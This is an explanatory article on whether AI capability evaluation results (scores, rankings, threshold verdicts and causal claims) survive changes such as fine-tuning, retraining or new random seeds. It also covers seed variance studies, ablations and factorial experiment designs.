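# Do AI capability evaluation results hold when the model or its training is changed?

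## What does it mean for an evaluation result to hold under a change?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. In most of these tests, evaluators give one model a set of questions or tasks, mark its answers and publish a score. People then apply the score beyond that model, to its next version, to copies that customers have trained further, to similar models from the same company, or to an argument about why the model did well. Lawmakers also rely on such scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with fixed marking rules) among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

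Whether a result still holds under this kind of reuse depends on how the tested model differs from the one someone now cares about. So it helps to start with how a model is made.

### From pretraining to release

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which can number in the billions and are set by training. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge general corpus. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the base model on example answers and then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along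 the way and releases one of the late ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It can be done by the developer, often by a customer, and by anyone with the hardware if the weights are public.

Each training stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so an early change can affect every later stage. Models also vary by chance, because a random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds therefore produce somewhat different models.

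Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model with its parameters and architecture alone. A released product also includes a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, a procedure for picking each next piece, hidden prompts, content filters and sometimes outside tools, all of which they treat as background conditions of the test. They admit that this division is largely a convention. Under it, changing the prompt leaves the model the same, but even one step of fine-tuning makes a new model. A score for the original is then, strictly speaking, evidence about a different model from the fine-tuned copy.

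### Scores, rankings, verdicts and causes

The raw material of an evaluation is a pile of marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the average mark as an empirical error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the correct answer, ℓ is the rule that turns a mismatch into an error, and n is the number of questions. A model with an error of 38 percent has a score of 62.

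People draw four kinds of result from such averages. The first is the score itself, such as 62 for model A. A ranking orders the models, such as A above B. A threshold verdict compares the score with a level set in advance, such as the one at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. A causal claim gives a reason for the score, for example that A does well because its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics.

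There is good evidence from changes to the test that one of these results can hold while another changes. A claim that "the result held" therefore needs to specify which result. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount the history of ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019, following the original collection method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. Resampling the evaluation data changed the top-ranked model for school grades more than half the time, but every model still predicted poorly.

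### Target, modifier, domain, tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition that forces this kind of specificity. Robustness, in their account, has four parts. The target is the thing that should stay put. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that count. The tolerance is how far the target may move and still pass as stable. In a footnote they put it as a formula. A target T is robust to a modifier M, in a domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

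d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

where d is some measure of distance between two values of the target.

They wrote mainly about models in use, where the usual worry is that incoming data drift away from the training data. But they allow almost anything in the machine-learning pipeline to be the target or the modifier, provided the modifier comes before the target, because changing a later step can't affect an earlier one. An evaluation result comes after all of training, so it can be the target, with the training data, the reinforcement learning or the final weights as the modifier, as long as the test stays fixed.

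The term do(M = m) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks the difference between setting a thing and merely observing it. Suppose that models with a lot of computer code in their pretraining data tend to score well at mathematics. That might be the code. It might also be that the companies with the most code have the biggest computers. Comparing the models that happen to exist mixes the two explanations. Writing do(code share = 30 percent) means something else: take the training process, set the share of code to 30 percent, let that alter whatever it alters, leave the rest alone, and look at the score. (For some features nobody can do this without moving other causes of the score at the same time, which limits the conclusions that an evaluation can support.)

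Freiesleben and Grote call a target robust if it would remain stable under the change, whether or not anyone makes that change. A developer can therefore truthfully call a result robust without doing any extra training, but still needs grounds for the claim. Because the claim must hold "for every m in D", one bad case in the domain refutes it. Ten good cases do not establish it unless there is reason to think the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

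The definition also shows that the word "robust" means little on its own. A target is trivially robust to a modifier that has no causal influence on it, and to any modifier if the tolerance is generous enough. Freiesleben and Grote want the tolerance to depend on how the model is used, and to be much tighter for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

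They leave the distance d open, and for evaluation results that choice matters most. For a score, the natural distance is the number of points it moved. For a ranking, it is the number of pairs that swapped places. A verdict either flips or stays the same, so its distance is one or zero, and only a tolerance that accepts every result would accept a flipped verdict. For a causal claim, the distance is the change in the size of the effect, or just in its sign if the claim was only that the effect is positive.

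### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, models A and B score 62 and 58 on a test with a threshold of 65, so both get the verdict "below". The developer trained B exactly like A but without a body of mathematical text, and concludes that including the text raises the score by 4 points. A score holds if it moves by no more than 5 points, and the estimated effect holds if it moves by no more than 2.

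Now a change to the training adds 10 points to both models. The scores become 72 and 68. They have moved far beyond the tolerance, the ranking is intact, and the verdict "below 65" is false for both. The causal claim comes through untouched, because the gap is still 4. Other changes to the same two models break the results in other combinations:

| Points added to A and B | New scores | Scores (tolerance 5) | Ranking | Verdict "below 65" | Effect of the text (tolerance 2) |
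|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 72 and 68 | fail | holds | fails for both | holds at 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 66 and 62 | hold | holds | fails for A only | holds at 4 |
| 0 and 5 | 62 and 63 | hold | reversed | holds for both | fails at −1 |
| 7 and 10 | 69 and 68 | fail | holds | fails for both | fails at 1 |

A ranking holds under any change that raises all models' scores equally. It may not hold when models score close together and respond differently to the change. Whether a verdict holds depends on the margin. Model A was 3 points below the threshold, so a 4-point gain was enough to overturn the verdict, even though hardly anyone would call that a change in the score. No drop in performance can overturn a finding of "below". The change in the last row is the easiest to miss because the ranking holds. A reader who checked only the ranking would conclude that the mathematical text still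 matters as much as before, when three quarters of its apparent effect has gone.

### Three ways to change a model

The formula is vague about which object undergoes the change. Suppose a model scores 62 on a chemistry test, and its pretraining data included ten thousand chemistry papers. Asking whether it would have scored 62 without those papers could describe at least three different experiments.

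One way is for the developer to modify this model's finished weights, perhaps by training it to suppress what it learned from the papers or by switching off an internal component. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose predictions run through a small number of readable internal components, and places its method in this category. The method addresses what the paper calls a "fixed model question": which components a training example and a piece of test behaviour share, and what happens if someone intervenes on them. The paper contrasts this with a question that research on training data often addresses, which is the average effect, over several runs, of removing the data and training again.

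Retraining without the papers produces a sibling model, which otherwise follows the same recipe but has its own weights and may also differ by chance. *GUDA* (2026), a method for tracing the output of image generators back to groups of training data, explicitly adopts this reading. Its "counterfactual" compares a model trained with a group of data to a model trained without it, which the paper distinguishes from a causal counterfactual about one individual unit. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, *GUDA* approximates the sibling by unlearning, which alters the finished model to remove the group's influence. The approximation is only as good as the match between the altered model and the sibling.

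The remaining experiment keeps this very model but edits its history. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define it precisely. Let a stage S be a set of training steps. In the imagined run, every step outside S goes ahead as usual, and at every step inside S the weights simply stay where they are. With γ as the measure of performance on an input x, the effect of the stage is

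τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

where θ stands for the final weights. Only the left-hand term is observable, because the real run included the stage. The later steps differ too, even with identical data, since they start from different weights. Zhang and colleagues complain that most research on training data is about the "average model" that a dataset would produce, which is of little help to someone who wants to know where one deployed model got a bad habit. They estimate the missing term without retraining, by a straight-line approximation along the recorded path of the weights.

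A training recipe's average result can differ a good deal from the result of a single run. Without chemistry papers, the recipe might produce models that score 60 on average, even though this particular run would have scored 55 without them.

Experiments similar to these three can disagree substantially in practice, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* They define a question about a training example's influence by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. They varied one choice at a time and ranked the training examples by influence, using a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a setting that is simple enough for accurate calculation and has a single best solution. Updating the finished model with one training step on an example gave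 a ranking almost uncorrelated with the one from increasing that example's weight by a tiny amount and letting the model settle at a new optimum. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also led to diverging rankings. These disagreements were not due to approximation error, because the quantities compared were exact. Li and colleagues measured that error separately by fixing the question and comparing shortcuts with exact answers, and found that it grew with the size of the change.

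That result concerns the influence of single examples in a toy model, which is far from a language model's benchmark score. The size of the disagreement may well not carry over, but the logical point does. Someone worried about what customers will do to released weights needs evidence about the altered model. A team planning its next pretraining run needs evidence about the sibling, and an auditor tracing a fault in a deployed system needs evidence about the edited history. Evidence about one supports a conclusion about another only with an argument that connects them.

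### What a single evaluation can support

One evaluation gives the value of the target at one setting of the modifier, but the formula compares two settings. The second value has to come from elsewhere, and recent work on benchmark validity provides a useful way to keep track of what is used to fill it in.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt validity theory, the study of when a test score justifies a conclusion, from psychology and education. They write an inference from a benchmark as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the conclusion I. The best understood case is generalization to new questions of the same kind, which is justified if the test data are independent of the model, the questions are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. Extending a score to other benchmarks also requires assuming that performance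 is stable across them, and extending it to a whole task, such as image classification, requires assuming that the benchmark captures what matters about the task.

In each of these steps the model stays the same and the test varies. Extending the result to a changed model is a further step, which requires the changed model's result to lie within the tolerance. Testing the original model on more questions cannot establish that. Freiesleben and Zezulka report one case in which researchers varied the training. Salaudeen and Hardt took six learning algorithms that had brought progress on ImageNet, trained models with them on a different image collection, and found similar gains. This is good evidence about siblings and about which training methods are better, but it doesn't show what happens to a particular trained network when someone fine-tunes it.

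A causal finding about one version of an AI system may also not hold for another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others, separates internal validity (whether access caused the difference) from external validity (where else the finding applies). A sound randomized trial establishes internal validity, but the guidelines list other versions of the AI system among the things the finding does not automatically extend to.

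A deeper reason that a score may not hold under a change is that different things can produce the same score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin give two cases where a high score measured something else. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, succeeded on tests of logical inference largely by using three crude rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples built to defeat those rules. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard dataset of causes and effects. If two models both score 62, one through skill and the other through contamination, meaning that the test questions were in its training data, the scores alone can't distinguish them. If both were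 retrained without those questions, the contaminated model's score would collapse while the other's would barely move.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, conclude that an evaluation needs a stated theory of capability, because treating a score as evidence of ability already presupposes one. The theory behind nearly all benchmarks is that a score equals true ability plus random error. They argue that this fails for AI systems, whose errors shift systematically with wording, settings and context, and they write the mark on a question as

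φ = θ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + ε

with θ for ability and ε for random error. For a changed model this matters a great deal. If fine-tuning adds 10 points, the gain may lie in θ, or the model may just have stopped stumbling over the phrasing of the questions. A claim about the score fails either way. A claim about the ability fails only if θ moved.

Their own experiment suggests that the choice of theory affects some results more than others. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and computed ability in several ways. Plain averaging and item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question, produced mostly the same ranking but different ability levels. For example, one Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. The evidence is modest because the models were small and the tasks short,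 but it fits the ImageNet pattern, in which rankings held up better than scores.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, goes further and argues that inferring capability from benchmark performance always assumes that the performance transfers, which the benchmark itself cannot test, and that a whole field can therefore end up training models to fit its own tests. The paper supports this with conceptual argument and an audit of a single research proposal. It does not measure how often the assumption fails, and the claim in its most general form seems stronger than the evidence supports.

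Harding and Sharadin's theory bears most directly on verdicts. Roughly, they hold that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". "Trying" means only that the task is the best explanation of the model's output. One such set of conditions is therefore enough to show that a model can do a task, but the claim that it cannot covers every prompt, tool and sampling method that anyone might use, so a low score under one prompt is weak evidence for it.

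Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure has four steps: define the inference, state its conditions, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Suppose model A scores 62, and a regulator wants the verdict that it is below 65 to cover fine-tuned copies. The inference might be that no copy fine-tuned on up to 1,000 examples reaches 65. This requires at least three conditions: the original test brought out A's full ability, such fine-tuning adds less than 3 points, and the score is precise enough to distinguish 62 from 65. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 62 has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the verdict is uncertain even for the original model. With 10,000 questions, the margin of error falls to about 1 point, and the evaluator can go on to fine-tune some copies, including some trained on material that resembles the test.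 If 200 examples add 1 point and 1,000 examples add 10, the evaluator has to limit the claim to copies trained on up to 200 examples.

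## Would the same training recipe give the same result again?

The smallest change a developer can make to a training run is to use a new random seed with the same data, code and settings. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so a result that changes with the seed depends on chance.

For some results this luck doesn't matter. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one particular set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. If a regulator tests a model and then lets that same model onto the market, the result is about the artifact, so it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced. But a claim that a certain dataset improves a model's mathematics is about a procedure, and so is a forecast about the next model from the same recipe. For those claims, one trained model is a sample of one, even if it is tested on many questions.

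Sellam and colleagues trained the language model BERT 25 times with different random seeds and compared the results with the original release, which thousands of papers had relied on. The original scored within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse on a reading-comprehension test. Their training setup differed slightly from the original, so luck is not the only possible explanation for these differences.

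### Question error and run error

A single score depends partly on chance, both in which questions the evaluator used and in how the developer's training run turned out. Researchers usually measure each effect with a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average.

For a test of n questions and an accuracy of p, the question error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50 percent, that is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 points. Now suppose that underlying accuracy also varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two kinds of luck are independent, their squares add up:

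one run: 1.58² + 2² = 6.5

gap between two runs: √(6.5 + 6.5) = 3.6 points

Two runs of the same recipe would then differ by 4 points or more about one time in four. In the invented example of models A and B, the developer attributed a 4-point gap to a body of mathematical text. With errors of this size, the gap would be very weak evidence for that conclusion.

A longer test helps only a little. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation of the gap between the recipes' scores falls from 3.6 to 2.9 points, because adding questions doesn't reduce the run error. Training each recipe with five seeds and comparing the averages works better. This divides the squared run error by five, from 4 to 0.8, so the gap between the averages has a standard deviation of √(2 × (2.5 + 0.8)), or about 2.6 points.

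These calculations assume that each recipe is tested on its own random set of questions, but evaluators nearly always give both models the same test. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers both scores, and the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. More of the error cancels when the models' marks correlate more strongly from question to question. The figure of 2.6 also assumes that the five runs of a recipe succeed on the same questions, so averaging their scores doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. If the runs succeed on partly different questions, averaging removes some of that error too. The table shows the results if the marks of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5.

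| Assumption | Gap between single runs | Gap between averages of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each recipe; runs of one recipe succeed on the same questions | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Different questions for each recipe; marks correlate at 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Same questions for both recipes; marks correlate at 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Testing the models on the same questions barely helps when comparing single training runs, because most of the error comes from variation in training. It helps a good deal when there are several runs of each recipe.

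Seeds can be shared as well. Sellam and colleagues describe a paired design, in which researchers take several pretrained models, apply the change to each and compare every changed model with its original. A lucky seed then helps both versions, so its effect mostly cancels in the comparison. Some recipes are too different to pair, for instance when their architectures differ. The correlation between their results is then unknown, and Sellam and colleagues set it to zero. They consider this fairly safe, because it overstates the error unless good luck for one recipe tends to come with bad luck for the other. To estimate the error without assuming how it is distributed, they repeatedly draw new sets of seeds and questions from the ones available, allowing repeats, and measure how much the average changes.

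### Steady averages, shifting answers

The 2 points in these calculations were an assumption. The most systematic source for a measured value is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended Pythia, an open family of research models. It added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs. Each run had its own starting weights and data order.

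For models of a given size, accuracy was mostly consistent across random seeds. This consistency is informative only on the easier tests. On the harder ones, such as the Challenge version of the ARC science questions, every model performed at chance level, and scores produced by guessing will look steady however the models are trained.

The individual answers were much less steady. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the first seed, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

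κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two runs give identical answers, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four options per question, all chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions.

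Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can also get similar scores while answering different questions correctly. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a descendant of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the runs averaged 68 percent, but any two runs were both right on only 58 percent of the questions. Each run was therefore right on about 10 percent of the questions that the other got wrong, and these differences cancelled out in the score. The runs agreed more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 85 percent and two runs gave the same answer 95 percent of the time.

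High accuracy limits this kind of disagreement. Two runs that each get 95 percent right must agree on at least 90 percent of the questions, while two runs at 60 percent could agree on as few as 20 percent. The small models in *PolyPythias* were often close to guessing, so strong models would probably disagree less on the same easy questions than a kappa of 0.5 suggests. They could still disagree often on tests they find hard.

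A model's overall score can therefore hold across random seeds even when its results on particular questions do not. Compressing a finished model can have a similar effect. A steady average over a thousand questions does not help an evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a model can carry out one particular step in making a dangerous substance.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found exceptions to the steady averages. They counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on a test was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both among the ten at the largest size, 410 million parameters. These two were also the only runs in which the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, suddenly spiked. Someone who had trained only three of those ten models would have missed both outliers 47 percent of the time.

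### How far do scores move?

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) discusses models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), a common size for academic experiments. Changing such a model's initial weights or reshuffling its training data can change its accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Allen-Zhu warns that a 2-point gain at this scale often comes from these changes alone, and uses artificial tasks to compare architectures instead.

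Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found much less variation between runs at 3 billion parameters. They were testing whether a short warm-up on an artificial language of nested brackets improves later pretraining. They ran most configurations once but trained the most important one with three random seeds. Without the warm-up, the average over ten tests was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The benefit of the warm-up varied even less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

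On their grammar test, BLiMP, by contrast, the score without the warm-up ranged from 79.7 to 81.3, and the estimated effect of the warm-up ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. With one seed, the team could have reported either that bracket training slightly harms grammar or that it helps. All these figures are averages over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which smooths out some noise. In six of 12 BLiMP comparisons, the effect at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average.

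The smallest figure, a standard deviation of 0.1, comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained models on documents labelled with their web addresses and ran each experiment once. To measure the noise, they took an ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter run that was 90 percent complete and finished it three times with different data. The average scores across ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6.

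Gao and colleagues offer this as a sign that their experiments have low variance, but it captures only a small part of the random variation, because all three models share their starting weights and nine tenths of their training. A new seed would have changed both. The method's gain of 1 point at this size is much larger than 0.1. The three seeds of Yamaguchi and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which implies about 0.35 for the gap between two single runs. If that carries over to this recipe, a 1-point gain is still nearly three standard deviations. Better evidence for the method is that it raised the average in all six combinations of model size and data that Gao and colleagues tried, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

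At the other extreme, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks building better training data before rerunning one configuration with new random seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had written down.

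| Study | What differed between runs | Measure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu | Starting weights, data order or both | Benchmark accuracy | 2 to 4 points |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Starting weights and data order | Average of ten tests | 0.5 points |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Starting weights and data order | One test (OpenBookQA) | 2.0 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Data in the last tenth of training | Average of ten tests | 0.2 points |
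| Gao and colleagues | Data in the last tenth of training | One test (CommonsenseQA) | 1.7 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Starting weights and data order in fine-tuning | Average of a three-part test | 7.7 points |

Much of the contradiction disappears when single tests are compared with single tests. OpenBookQA scores moved by 2 points in a study whose ten-test average moved by half a point, and 2 points is within the range Allen-Zhu gives. Averages are steadier because a new seed tends to raise scores on some tests and lower them on others. If scores on the ten tests of Yamaguchi and colleagues had moved independently, their average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.2, close to the 0.25 observed. This calculation uses only three runs, but it suggests that the seed affects which tests the model does well on more than how good the model is overall.

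The Greek result needs a different explanation, since it is also an average. Most of the fall came from one of the three parts, a logic test, where the unlucky run scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the swings on this test to changes in how the model answered. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled "true" from 85 to 17 percent, because the model labelled them "unknown" instead. The unlucky run also left out the requested final answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. So the seed may have changed how the model answered more than its ability to solve the problems. Other properties hardly changed, and all three runs reasoned in Greek at similar length.

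Three runs are also too few to estimate the size of the variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming the true value is 4.4, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 for an effect half that size, both of which were more than their resources allowed.

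Training settings may matter too. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the steadiness of their runs partly to large batches, in which each update averages over about 2 million tokens. This is plausible, but they used the same batch size for every seed, so their comparison can't confirm it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether their model's design, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, amplifies the effect of the seed.

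### When runs fall into two clusters

Some abilities have no typical score across runs, although the arithmetic so far has treated run error as a spread around one. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds at each of many model sizes, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and one that had not, with few runs in between.

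When some runs of the same recipe score high and the others score low, the average can be far from the score of any single run. If 60 percent of runs score 90 and the rest score 5, the mean is 56, but a developer who trains one model will get either 90 or 5.

This bears on a long dispute about emergence, the sudden appearance in larger models of abilities that smaller ones lack. Researchers usually train one model per size and plot the scores. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises gradually, from 40 percent at one size to 60 percent at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 36 percent chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like a sudden gain, and a 16 percent chance of the reverse, which looks as if the skill got worse with size. Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and nearly straight curves for the same counting task, depending only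 on the seed. In their addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they replaced exact marking with the model's loss on its worst digit, which varies continuously. In this case at least, the gap between success and failure is real, contrary to an older explanation that emergence is an illusion created by all-or-nothing marking. On that view, a model that gets 39 of 40 digits right scores zero, and a smoother measure would show steady progress.

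Model size mattered as well as chance. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, at any width, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. There was a minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone with only one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

The evidence for language models is less direct, because training 80 of them from scratch would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on news text mixed with practice questions for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and did this 80 times for each proportion of practice questions. With 10 percent practice questions, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero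 and the other scoring 25 percent or more. With 5 percent, most failed, and with more than 20 percent, all scored at roughly the level of guessing or better.

Guessing among four options scores 25 percent, so the main difference between the two groups was whether a model had learned to answer in the required form. Practice with the form of a test can also explain apparent emergence without any role for chance. The models in this experiment also shared nearly all of their original weights. The experiment therefore shows that two clusters can arise in a language model on a real benchmark, but not how often they arise in ordinary pretraining.

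When results from different seeds fall into clusters, findings about whether a model can do something are the least reliable. A finding that a model cannot do something may be true of the model tested but false of most models trained from the same recipe with other seeds. One exception is enough to refute a claim that the finding holds for every seed. A more practical claim is that it holds for most seeds, but a few runs cannot establish even that. If three seeds agree, up to 63 percent of seeds could still disagree, at the usual 95 percent confidence. If ten agree, the limit is 26 percent.

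### The cost of repeating a run

The obvious remedy is to train more models, but the cost rises steeply with model size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who introduced the models behind *PolyPythias* in their paper *Pythia*, considered training with many seeds and decided against it. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing, which they called "ruinously expensive". Their largest model, with 12 billion parameters, took 72,300 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used for training), about 28 times the 2,540 hours for the model with 410 million. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for this reason. They mention ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public.

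Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, cost far more still to train, and developers rarely repeat such a run. How much their scores depend on the seed is therefore an open question, and smaller experiments give mixed evidence. Larger models may be more dependable on any given skill. With the same 10 percent of practice questions that split the half-billion-parameter Qwen models into two groups, all the 1.5-billion-parameter ones performed at about the level of guessing or above. But new skills first appear in frontier models, and a skill that models have only just become able to learn is the kind most likely to depend on the seed. Dangerous-capability thresholds often concern such skills.

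Developers can repeat the cheaper, later stages of training. Fine-tuning one base model five times shows how much chance in fine-tuning changes a score, and the Greek experiment suggests that the effect can be large. It doesn't show the effect of chance in training the base model, because all five copies start from the same one.

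## How do ablations and sensitivity analyses test what a result depends on?

Repeated runs show how much a result varies by chance. To find out what else it depends on, a developer has to change something on purpose and measure the result again. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system or its training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a sensitivity analysis as changing a parameter instead. For example, a developer might try several shares of code in the training data. A sensitivity analysis can reveal that a result holds only in a narrow range of settings, because it tests several values where an ablation compares only two versions.

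### The procedure

Suppose a model scores 62 on a mathematics test, and its training data included a collection of textbooks and a collection of worked solutions. The developer wants to know whether the score depends on the textbooks. A sound test has six steps:

1. State the result and the tolerance before seeing any new scores. Here the score holds if it stays within 3 points.
2. Choose the modifier. Here it is the presence or absence of the textbooks.
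3. Specify what replaces the removed part.
4. Decide which training settings to re-tune for the altered recipe and which to keep.
5. Train both versions several times, with matching random seeds where possible.
6. Compare the difference with the variation between runs, and then with the tolerance.

The third step, deciding what (if anything) replaces the removed part, is easy to overlook. If the textbooks made up 5 percent of the training text, the developer could train on 5 percent less text, repeat some of the remaining text, or add ordinary web pages. The first option also shortens the training, and the last compares textbooks with web pages rather than with nothing. *AblationBench* (2025), which studies how well AI systems plan ablations, asked human participants to choose between removing, replacing and adding a part, and to list the replacements they would test.

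The same problem arises with parts of the model itself. *NanoResearch* (2026), a system that automates research, includes a rule that if removing a component changes the model's capacity a lot, the ablation plan should add a control version that compensates for the change. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, added a gate to each attention layer and narrowed other layers to keep the number of active parameters about the same. That experiment tests whether a gate is a good use of parameters, and adding the gate without narrowing other layers might give better results.

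### Why one change at a time can mislead

Now suppose the developer trains all four combinations of the two data sources and gets these scores:

| | Without worked solutions | With worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Without textbooks | 40 | 60 |
| With textbooks | 60 | 62 |

Removing the textbooks from the full recipe lowers the score by 2 points, and so does removing the worked solutions. Removing both lowers it by 22 points, because the model can learn most of the same things from either source. A developer who ran only the first two ablations might conclude that the score hardly depends on either source, since both losses are within the tolerance of 3.

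Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. The size of the interaction is the effect of the textbooks with worked solutions, minus their effect without:

(62 − 60) − (60 − 40) = 2 − 20 = −18

If the interaction between the two sources is zero, their effects add up. A negative interaction means that the sources overlap, and a positive one means that each adds more when the other is present. For example, a model might score 60 with both sources and 40 with one or neither. Adding either source to the bare recipe then gains nothing, while removing either from the full recipe lowers the score by 20 points. Those two losses sum to 40 points, twice what the sources contribute together.

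The score holds without the textbooks as long as the worked solutions stay, but not if both are removed.

### Factorial designs

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends changing one factor at a time as a starting point when there are many parameters and little time, but warns that this method can't detect interactions between factors. A full factorial design can detect them because it tests every combination of settings, but k factors with L settings each require Lᵏ recipes. A fractional design needs fewer recipes because it tests only a balanced selection of the combinations.

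| Design for five on/off factors | Recipes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6 | Each factor's effect with the others at one setting |
| Half of the combinations | 16 | Average effects and pairwise interactions, if larger interactions are negligible |
| All combinations | 32 | Average effects and all interactions |

The extra runs also make the estimates more precise. In a 16-recipe design, the estimate for each factor compares the average of eight runs with the average of eight others. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the estimate has a standard deviation of σ/2. A one-at-a-time comparison of two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4σ. Reducing that to σ/2 would take eight runs of each of the six recipes, or 48 in all.

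Sengupta's experiment used the 16-recipe design, with two seeds per recipe, to test five published improvements on models with about 51 million active parameters. It measured loss on held-out text, where lower is better, rather than capability scores. Adding one of the improvements, the gate, to a baseline without the others lowered the loss by 0.019. Averaged over the 16 recipes, the gate raised the loss by 0.002, within the noise. Testing each improvement alone against the baseline would therefore have shown a gain from the gate that mostly disappeared when it was combined with the others.

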